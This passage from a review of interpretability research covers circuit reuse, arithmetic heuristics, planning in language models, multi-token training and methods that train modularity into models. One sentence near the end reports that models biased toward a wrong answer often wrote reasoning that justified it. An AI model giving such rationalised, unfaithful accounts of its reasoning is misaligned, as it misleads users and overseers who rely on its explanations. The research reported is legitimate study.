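Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question concerns is not yet available when the inhibition heads run. If so, reuse fails here because the information arrives too late, just as models could not look up a stored fact after the layers that held it had run.

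They picked the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the naming task, so 78% is not typical. They also traced circuits for choosing a possible end year for an event and for giving a country's capital. Only 17% to 25% of the components in these circuits also belonged to the naming or colour circuit. By the same measure, 25 of the 28 heads in the colour circuit (89%) also belonged to the naming circuit.

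The few shared components had recognisable functions. Three induction heads contributed to the tasks on names, colours and years, and four of the seven heads that retrieved the capital were mover heads from the other tasks. In this model, reuse seems common for single steps, such as finding a repetition or copying a token, and less common for whole circuits. One reused mover head was oversensitive to the word "brown", which caused a large share of the colour mistakes.

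The overlap was smaller in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten heads with the most direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But several of the naming heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads in the colour task, though they were not among its top ten. A larger model may have many heads that can copy a token and rely on different ones in different tasks. It would then be reusing an operation but implementing it in several heads, which does not fit porby's "maximally reusable modules".

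### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, by tracing features instead of heads. They trained a replacement for the model's feedforward layers with 30 million features, each active only occasionally. For a given prompt, they calculated how these features influence one another and the output, and removed the weakest influences to get a readable graph. They then tested the graph's predictions by changing the features' activity in the original model.

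In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Graphs of the model's computation contained features for "small", "opposite" and "large" that respond to several languages, and separate features that track which language to answer in. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in all three languages. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features made it give the opposite of "hot" in each. These interventions are much better evidence of reuse than a feature being active in several languages, because they show that later steps can use the same input in each language. However, the interventions required unnaturally strong signals. For example, the synonym features had to be six times as active as in the prompt they came from.

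Lindsey and colleagues then compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. This fits the earlier finding that Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the final layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. English still had a special role because the shared features were more strongly connected to English output words.

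The model reuses part of its addition circuitry in quite different contexts. To add 36 and 59, it estimates the sum and, in parallel, works out the last digit. For the last digit, it uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end of a time interval, and in a column of steadily rising costs.

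Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in both arithmetic problems and citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, so a model can calculate the year by adding the volume number to 1959. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The model can also use the result of an addition without outputting it. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the answer 9 more likely but also feed into the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger.

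So the model does some of the routing that the neural race theory assumed. It can recognise a hidden addition problem, select the right numbers and send them to shared machinery. How it does this is still largely unknown, partly because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are selected successes. These examples show that wide reuse occurs in a large model, but not how common it is.

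### Many small rules for arithmetic

Adding by rough size and last digit is quite unlike the column addition taught at school. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar mix of partial methods in four other models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. In these models, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feedforward neurons in the later layers produce the answer.

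In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operator to simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others may respond because the first number is even or because an operand falls within a certain range. No single rule determines the answer, but together they usually give 158 the highest score. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

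This counts against the idea that training produces one general procedure for each operation. About 45% of the neurons important for each operator were not important for any of the others. But the rules, though narrow, are widely useful. With whole numbers up to 1,000, about 26,000 subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, and the same neuron can help with all of them. The last-digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a narrow rule, yet it helps with tables and citations.

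Nikankin and colleagues looked for a compact solution replacing these heuristics later in Pythia-6.9B's training and did not find one. Such a replacement did occur in a small transformer that learned to combine facts about invented people. Pythia-6.9B relied on heuristics from the earliest checkpoint at which it did arithmetic well, and those that survived to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to accuracy at earlier checkpoints. However, the models in this study treat most numbers as single tokens, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. Models that read each digit separately may learn a more general method.

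Models also don't reliably reuse their arithmetic computations when the wording changes. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) the same 2,000 problems in digits and in words. They used attribution patching to select the top 1% of feedforward neurons for each format, then measured how much each set overlapped with the one for digits.

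| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the neurons for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 6.9% |

Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation for Italian was 0.47 and not statistically significant. Within each model, answers to problems written in words were more often correct when the neurons for digits contributed more. When these neurons contributed little, the answer was almost always wrong, but a strong contribution did not guarantee a correct answer.

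Lower overlap could be partly due to wrong answers. De Varda and colleagues traced the neurons behind each model's own answers, right or wrong, so the Italian sets come mostly from mistakes. To check how much this mattered, they chose samples from Llama-3.1-8B in which 80% of the answers in every format were correct. In these samples, the neurons selected for any one format predicted accuracy in all the others. This supports the idea that the model has a common arithmetic circuit, which it uses more successfully in some formats than in others, although shared neurons alone can't show that it carries out the same procedure in each.

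### Interpreting overlap

Overlaps of 14.5% and 78% are hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols, for example by copying, reversing or repeating them, and searched for a small set of neurons sufficient for each operation. Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 20% and 30%. But the largest circuit contained 39% of the neurons, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of 24%.

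| Circuits compared | Measured overlap | Overlap of random sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Names and colours, GPT-2 Medium | 78% | about 4% |
| Arithmetic in digits and in English words | 14.5% | about 0.5% |
| Most pairs of string edits | 20–30% | at most 24% |

By this comparison, the 14.5% for arithmetic is stronger evidence of sharing than the 20–30% for string edits. But random sets of heads are an easy baseline to beat, because some heads matter in almost every task. Suppose that only 50 of GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads ever matter much. Two unrelated tasks that each used a random 28 of those 50 would still overlap by about 39% on average. The circuits for years and capitals are therefore a better comparison for Merullo and colleagues' result than random heads.

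The measured overlap also depends on the criterion for including a part in a circuit. In the antonym example, 20 of the 27 multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku (74%) were active in all three languages, but only 10 (37%) had enough influence to appear in all three graphs. Similarly, comparing only the top ten heads in GPT-2 XL misses heads that do the same job in both tasks but fall outside the top ten in one of them.

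Large overlap also doesn't guarantee that two circuits do similar work. The string-edit circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting its symbols had unusually high overlaps of 36% to 42%, yet they performed relatively poorly on one another's tasks. For some language tasks, however, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits with few parts in common could partly replace each other. Researchers therefore have to check what the shared parts do, as Merullo and colleagues did by examining where the mover heads attended and which tokens they promoted.

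Mondorf and colleagues also tried combining circuits. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could write a string with its last symbol doubled, but the two together succeeded 78% of the time. This suggests the circuits contain parts that can work in new combinations. But the combined circuit also keeps more of the model active, and combining circuits sometimes made them worse at their original tasks. For example, adding the swapping circuit to the reversing circuit reduced accuracy on reversal from 96% to 45%.

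### Shared reasoning or a shared answer

Tasks with similar answers can appear to share a mechanism even when they don't. Mondorf and colleagues' copying circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for reproducing the full model's output on a task that swaps the first and last symbols of a string. A circuit that just copies still gets the middle of the string right. It scored only 0.01 on the symbols that differ between the two tasks.

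The same problem affects *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026), in which Li, Khargonekar and Shen study how models weigh evidence. They changed how many times two symbols appeared in a long sequence and measured how Pythia-410M's preference between "yes" and "no" shifted. They then ablated the eight attention heads most responsible for the shift in a task with ordinary sentences. In this task, the model read 16 reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and had to judge which state had more support.

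Ablating these eight heads reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating eight heads selected on the sentences reduced it by 15.2 points, and ablating random heads from the same layers reduced it by 0.8. After subtracting the effect of random heads, ablating the heads found with symbols lowered accuracy about half as much as ablating those found with sentences. This is evidence of partial reuse between two quite different kinds of input.

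But both tasks required a "yes" or "no" answer, so the shared heads might help write the answer without weighing any evidence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these explanations. Some of their other tests on symbols suggest that helping to write the answer is a large part of what such heads do. In these tests, they selected heads while the model chose between the words "various" and "successful", then changed the answer words. With "yes" and "no", ablating the same heads removed 77% of the effect of changing the symbol counts, nearly as much as ablating heads newly selected for those words. With "cat" and "dog", it removed only 38%, compared with 64% for newly selected heads.

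Reuse also depended on the order of the symbols. Heads selected for one order sometimes worked well for another, but in other cases copying their outputs between prompts matched the expected change less closely than leaving the model alone. Changing the wording around the symbols did much less harm.

A better test would change the answer words while keeping the evidence, then replace the evidence with an unrelated question while keeping the answer words. Heads used to weigh evidence should matter only in the first case, and heads used to write "yes" or "no" should matter only in the second.

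### Backup components

Ablation can also hide reuse if another component takes over. Suppose head A adds 2 to the score of the correct answer, and head B adds nothing while A is active but 1.5 once A is ablated. Ablating A then lowers the score by only 0.5. If A serves five tasks and B can replace it in three, A may appear to serve only two.

Components can also compensate for the ablation of others without changing their own behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons that followed a particular arithmetic rule. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It did not fall further partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. To allow for such effects, Li and colleagues both ablate heads and, in a second test, replace the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts with different evidence. The second test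 can reveal the heads' influence even when other components preserve the answer after ablation.

Backup components make reuse harder to measure, but they are also evidence that training doesn't strongly penalise duplication, since a model trained under such a penalty would have few of them. Many overlapping rules that each contribute a little are easier to reconcile with a strong penalty, because each rule may also be needed for problems that the others don't cover.

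### What reuse can reveal about its cause

Finding reuse in a finished model doesn't establish why it developed, since shared weights, repetitive data and the neural race all predict it.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, use a minimal artificial task and a modified transformer to explain the structure of an induction head. They prove that training in this setting stays within a 19-dimensional part of the weight space, and find that only three of these dimensions account for the head's emergence. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. Since a single task that requires copying from context is enough to produce the head, induction heads need not emerge because they are useful in many tasks.

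It's unclear how model size affects reuse. The GPT-2 results fit the idea that models share parts because their capacity is limited, but Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. These results may not conflict, because the GPT-2 comparison counts the most influential heads and the Claude comparison counts active features. Larger models could represent more concepts in a common form while having more heads available to process them.

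The position in the text where reused parts operate matters for porby's explanation. Mover heads and arithmetic neurons act at the last position before the answer, where the loss on the next token can train them directly. De Varda and colleagues and Li and colleagues also measured components at that position. Much of the known reuse is therefore in parts that could have developed without any signal from later tokens.

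The heads that detect a repeated "Robert" or "pencil" are better candidates, because they store information at one position that is used at a later one. But that information may still be a breadcrumb, learned because knowing that a name has appeared before can help predict the word right after it. The previous-token head is a stronger case, because the small transformers trained on Conditioned Majority needed the losses at later positions to learn a similar first step. This explains why such a head exists, but the variety of tasks that use its output may still come from the data.

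## Do models prepare for particular futures?

Finally, porby argues that training blocks many forms of search in parallel over the tokens, because the model can't predict at early positions which specialised computation will be needed later. The claim allows specialisation where the text so far makes the future predictable. For example, if the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", a model can prepare both "night" and "light", which is a simple case of a probability-weighted blend. A model that worked out dozens of unlikely branches at different positions and compared the results later would be evidence against the claim. The claim doesn't cover a search that runs through the layers at a single position once the problem is known.

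porby's reasoning fits preparation better than it fits search. Suppose 30 positions each examine a different legal move in a chess game. If the purpose is to be ready for whichever move the text contains, only one of the 30 has done useful work. If the purpose is to choose the best move, the other 29 are useful too, because each lets a later position rule out a candidate. For that, the positions need the question in advance, but not the answer. The claim is therefore most plausible for searches whose question comes late in the text.

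### Reading later tokens from one state

Researchers first looked for preparation by trying to predict later tokens from a single internal state. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, *Future Lens* (Pal and colleagues, 2023), in which a linear probe could predict a model's output four tokens ahead, though only from some layers.

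A probe of this kind can succeed even when the model isn't planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, although the task requires no plan. Similarly, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", but it doesn't need that representation to predict the next word, "is". Hanna and Ameisen therefore count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words leading up to it.

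On ordinary text, a model's activations may contain little readable information about tokens several positions ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on three models' continuations of samples from a large text collection. Accuracy fell for tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only how common each token is. The probes were trained on 1,000 sequences, however, so they may have missed weaker signals.

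In rhyming couplets, however, probes at the line break before the second line could identify the rhyming word much more often, although it came about eight tokens later on average. This agrees with porby's exception for predictable futures, since a rhyme narrows down one word of the next line far more than the others. It also fits the earlier Gemma 2 result, where features with large effects on later text contributed little to forecasts of particular tokens.

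### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence of a specific plan comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to write couplets word by word, without much forethought.

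When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. Similar interventions at other positions did not affect the rhyme. The change in the middle of the line is more informative than the change at the end because it shows that the prepared word influences the words before it. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly sampled poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

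They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

A model with enough room can store both "rabbit" and "habit" instead of compromising between two futures. This is far from a broad search, however, because few words rhyme with "grab it" and also make sense after a line about a carrot. Each candidate therefore has a good chance of being useful.

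### How common is this kind of planning?

Nainani and colleagues turned the rhyme experiment into a general test. For the model to count as planning, a feature must promote a token that the model writes later. Weakening the feature at an earlier position must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. If weakening the feature has an effect only immediately before the later token, the model counts as improvising.

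They applied the test to Gemma 2 2B. Given the line about the carrot, the version trained to follow instructions wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word. On 60 short programming tasks that this model solves correctly, the test found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive on the other 36.

In one of the 13 tasks, the model had to sort pairs of school subjects and marks by mark. A feature for the "1" that selects the second item in each pair was active several tokens before the model reached the "1". Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma that introduces the sorting rule.

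The base model, which had no instruction training, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. In one of the planning tasks it failed, it was preparing two formulas at once, and suppressing the feature for the wrong formula led it to the right answer. So next-token training had already produced some planning, which instruction training seems to have refined.

The test requires the next token to change, so it selects features that affect the immediate prediction. The loss on the comma can train the model to represent the "1" without any signal from later positions. Such a feature may be what Wu and colleagues call a breadcrumb, so it is weak evidence that later losses produced the plan.

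Hanna and Ameisen gave a simple task to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because "accountant" will follow. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and of the two models in between, the larger did better. Features for the planned noun were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Making these features five times as strong helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on examples they had got wrong.

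On couplets, the Qwen3 models planned much less. The largest produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, it attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved the rhyme sound. Because the model can retrieve the sound this late, it can skip most of the preparation. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models represented a specific word slightly early, such as "night" before writing "in the night".

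In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme sound, subtracted the average for another sound, scaled up the difference, and added it to the activations at the end of a new line. This changed the rhyme in all the models. For example, steering Gemma 2 9B towards words like "night" changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

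Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line led up to its rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. All the models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models from about one billion parameters upward.

Part of the disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen may come from the tests. They compared lines written with and without steering, but kept steering the model while it produced the final word. Because the steering already supplied the rhyme, the rest of the line had less to contribute. Maar and colleagues removed that source of information, but a model can pass their test by choosing a suitable phrase just before the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the steering effect in the four couplets examined,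 and they usually mattered towards the end of the line. Preparation over a few words may therefore be common even if few models plan a whole line.

The position that controls the rhyme differs between models. Ma and Rui replaced a model's internal states with those from a run on a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the state at the line break switched the rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. That estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the same replacement had almost no effect, although probes could read the rhyme from the state at the line break. These models kept using the last word of the first line for the rhyme.

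The 70-billion-parameter model didn't use a plan at the line break, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model forms one there. Maar and colleagues also found pronounced effects at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma 3 27B to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyming word to the line break. This transfer is a good candidate for pre-caching because the rhyme helps little in predicting the first word of the next line. Only training without later losses could confirm it. The intervention measured the rhyme sound rather than a particular word. A record of the sound is useful for any line that could end with it, so it is closer to the general preparation that porby predicts than Claude's "rabbit" feature is.

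These models learn a separate planning circuit for each kind of task rather than one reusable module. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little to planning an answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe Qwen3's planning abilities as piecemeal. Still, the circuits often follow a similar pattern, in which a feature for the planned word activates features for the words before it.

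### A search that next-token training fails to learn

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute their models' failure on star-shaped graphs to the easy tokens in the answer. Suppose the prompt lists the connections 3→7, 7→1, 3→4 and 4→8 in random order, then gives 8 as the goal and 3 as the start. The answer is 3, 4, 8. Choosing 4 instead of 7 requires working back from the goal, but writing 8 after 4 only requires finding the connection that begins with 4.

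During training, the model always has the correct earlier nodes in its context. It can therefore use this lookup to predict every node except the one right after the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

With two arms and paths of five nodes, four nodes follow the start. A model that relies on the lookup predicts three of them with certainty and guesses the other, so its average loss is 0.69 ÷ 4, or about 0.17. When it has to write the path itself, it takes the wrong arm half the time. More data doesn't help, because the lookup works on every example.

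The easy tokens could have helped teach the search, since a model that had traced the whole path back from the goal could predict them too. But once the lookup has reduced their loss to almost zero, they provide hardly any signal. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes how this leaves one token per example to teach the search.

That explanation is still incomplete, because the remaining token has a high loss that gradient descent should act to reduce, and transformers of this type can represent a solution. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, also found that models can learn the task from correct earlier tokens in other settings. Frydenlund notes that Bachmann and Nagarajan's remedy, which hides the earlier nodes during training, did not work consistently.

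The result also depends on the arms never branching. In an FAQ on the paper, Nagarajan acknowledges that ordinary language does branch, so this particular shortcut is less of a danger there.

### Training on several tokens at once

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains models to predict the next several tokens from the same internal state. Each extra token has its own output layer on top of a shared network. When the model writes text, it uses only the ordinary next-token output, so any improvement must come from what the shared network learned. Developers already use versions of this method to train large models such as DeepSeek-V3.

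On star graphs with two paths of five nodes, models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50% accuracy. With half a million training examples, training models to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100%.

Removing the shortcut explains only part of the benefit. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every step, so the preceding node never determines the next one. Models given ordinary training began to learn this task, and results improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training was still better in most settings.

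They explain the remaining advantage using a two-layer model and a star graph with two paths of three nodes. To choose the middle node, the first layer has to find the goal and the second has to find the node that points to it. Each step is of little use without the other. The extra output helps because its target is the goal, which is already in the prompt, so it trains the first layer to attend to the goal even before the second layer can use the result.

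As in the neural race, each step's gradient grows with the strength of the other step. If both steps start at a strength of 0.01 and the extra output first raises one to 1, the gradient for the other becomes a hundred times as large. Huang and colleagues prove their result only for the simplified model, but found similar backward attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

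The method also helped on tasks without a graph. On 3-SAT, where a model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at once. On Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

### Looking ahead without writing

Latent lookahead, the method in *Thinking into the Future*, also adds training on later tokens, but it gives the model extra computation during generation by feeding internal states back in before the model outputs a token. These states can attend to one another in both directions, so information about a later token can change the prediction for the next one.

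In a small Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might allow either 1 or 3. If only 3 fits in another cell of the same row, the first cell must contain 1. An ordinary model has to fill in the first cell immediately, but a model with latent lookahead can work on the later cell before choosing.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The control adds the same number of extra positions, filled with "pause" tokens, but does not train them to predict later tokens.

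| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Extra positions account for about half of the gain on the small Sudoku and none of it on the large one. The rest could come from training on later tokens or from the repeated passes through the network, which pause tokens don't provide. The method still fails on almost two thirds of the large Sudokus and barely helps with mazes.

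### Poor training signal or uncertain future?

porby's explanation requires uncertainty about the future to be what prevents search. In the star graphs, the complete graph, the start and the goal were all available when the model had to choose an arm. The right choice followed from the prompt, so there was nothing left to guess about the future. Ordinary and multi-token training used the same kind of graph, and changing the training targets was enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 100%. The obstacle was the training signal.

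A Sudoku likewise contains the information needed to solve it, so a model's failure to solve one is not evidence for porby's explanation either. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a similar weakness limits planning in ordinary text. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" without having planned for it. The small myopia gap in GPT-2 is not conclusive, because cutting a signal may have little effect on a model that hardly used it.

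The successful models do not refute porby's claim, though, because none of these studies found the broad search over many branches that would count against it. In the star graphs, the models work backwards from the goal through successive layers, along a single chain of connections, so they don't need early positions to explore many branches in parallel. The planning found in language models is also narrow, usually involving one word, one rhyme sound or a few likely candidates.

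Uncertainty could still prevent such a search, but the evidence for this is weak. In the sine task, ordinary models kept preparing even when the preparation was useful only a tenth of the time. That preparation used few resources, though, and the same function worked at every position. A separate procedure for every branch would use more resources, so models might not keep it if it were useful just as rarely.

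A better test would give models a good training signal and vary only the uncertainty. It could use multi-token prediction on graphs with 2, 5 or 20 arms and place the goal either before or after the list of connections. If the goal came first, a model could search for it while reading the list. If the goal came last, work on any one arm would be relevant in only a half, a fifth or a twentieth of the graphs. The results would support porby's view if models searched across the list positions when the goal came first, but did so less as the number of arms grew when the goal came last. The experimenter would have to confirm the search by intervening on those positions, since a model could also solve the task entirely after reading the goal.

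### Searching in writing

Models can avoid much of this difficulty by writing their reasoning down. If a model considers a chess move and writes that the move loses the queen, it can use that result at every later position. It no longer has to anticipate at early positions which branch will matter, because it explores the branches one after another. *Thinking into the Future* notes that current reasoning models gain computation this way, extending the text before they settle on an answer.

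porby's claim does not rule out this kind of search, and success at it is no evidence of parallel search inside the model. Hanna and Ameisen also expect reinforcement learning on a model's own text to put more pressure on models to plan, because a bad early token then affects the result.

Written reasoning can also conceal planning. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. To write such a justification, a model must have some representation of the answer before the reasoning reaches it.

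## What happens when modularity is trained in

If ordinary training already produced clean modules, adding pressure toward them should change the model little and barely hurt its performance. Researchers can therefore learn something about ordinary training by adding that pressure and measuring both effects.

If training for modularity changes the model's organisation a lot and makes it perform much worse, that suggests the organisation produced by ordinary training was helping performance. If the organisation changes a lot but performance drops only a little, modular and mixed organisations probably work almost equally well for the ordinary training objective. In the earlier example of a state with room for two numbers, storing A and B separately worked exactly as well as storing A + B and A − B.

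However, the extra computation needed to make a model modular can mislead us about whether ordinary training favors modularity. A method may waste computation for reasons unrelated to modularity, or it may reveal parts that the ordinary model already has in a form that is hard to read.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They reduced the share they kept during training, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many entries.

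Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss while everything outside it stayed frozen at its average activation. They compared a sparse model with a dense model (one in which most weights are non-zero) that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Ablating the few parts of a circuit severely impaired performance on its task.

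In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind and another records which kind it is. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other tasks, so a small circuit isn't necessarily separate from the rest of the network. A tight limit on weights could even encourage sharing, because two copies of a circuit need twice as many connections as one.

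The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Some of the extra computation has technical causes, since the training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive and the software doesn't take full advantage of the zeros. Some is needed because untangled circuits take up more space. When Gao and colleagues widened a model without adding non-zero weights, it predicted better and its circuits became smaller.

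One of their experiments suggests that dense models contain similar circuits. A sparse model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. A very long list dilutes this average, so the model closes a nested list with only one bracket. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may fail for a different reason, but such a specific shared error makes it plausible that they use a similar method. The inefficiency of sparse models is therefore weak evidence that dense models lack such circuits.

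A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights have a describable function on their own, far more than in dense models. But Gao and colleagues found that circuits for more complex tasks still included neurons that also had other functions.

Other methods change how neurons are grouped. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that small image classifiers can be trained, with little loss of accuracy, to divide into groups of neurons with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. But groups with separate wiring don't necessarily have separate functions. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a later experiment by Golechha and colleagues in which a similar pressure produced smaller circuits without making the groups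 more specialised by task.

### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

A more direct way to create separation is to choose which text trains which weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking parts of the gradient. The model computes its predictions as usual, but chosen examples update only a designated part of the network, which the experimenter can later delete.

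In a model with 700 million parameters, researchers directed the gradient from 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on texts about hazardous biology by 1.69, but it raised the loss on general text by 1.94, probably because the model had come to use the same neurons for general text. After a short repair on general text and retraining on two biology examples, the loss remained 0.18 higher on the biology texts and 0.03 higher on general text. The method had therefore localised some knowledge of virology, but the initial deletion was not selective.

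Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Text labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. They added a second constraint by setting those weights to zero for some of the other text, so the rest of the model had to learn to work without them.

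When loss on general topics was equal, deleting this part left the model worse at biology than leaving the biology articles out of training did. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 350 steps of further training, compared with 50 for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. The constraint worsened performance on general topics about as much as cutting training compute by 5% to 6%.

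Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons in ordinary models that were strongly selective for biomedicine or any other academic subject. Ordinary training therefore doesn't seem to separate subjects, although a model can separate one with a modest drop in performance. The results come from models of different sizes and from different tests, but they suggest that next-token loss does little to encourage or discourage this kind of separation.

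Roland and colleagues tested several subjects at once and trained models of up to five billion parameters. They added small modules to each feedforward layer, one for each subject that a developer might want to restrict. Training on virology text, for example, activates both the main network and the virology module, but updates the main network only some of the time and the module every time. Training on general text updates the main network, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the network works with or without the module.

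A compute ratio of 0.61 means that a model's loss matches that of an ordinary model after 61% of its training. On children's stories divided by topic, the version with modules had a ratio of 0.94 on the main topics and 0.95 on topics whose module was active. Separate models trained without the restricted topics had a ratio of 0.96 on both.

When the developer switched off the module for stories about deadlines, the ratio on those stories was still 0.61. A model that had never trained on such stories had a ratio of 0.65, so the result does not mean the method failed. Stories about deadlines mostly require general English, which other stories also teach. Even an ability that developers deliberately separate therefore relies mostly on computation it shares with other abilities, and deleting its module removes only what is specific to it.

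The subject-specific part of what models learn seems to grow with size. As models grew from 50 million to five billion parameters, the ratio on removed subjects fell, both for models with modules and for models trained without the restricted text. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general language, while larger ones learn more that is specific to each subject. This agrees with the theory that models learn rarer skills as they grow. However, the largest sizes had only one training run each.

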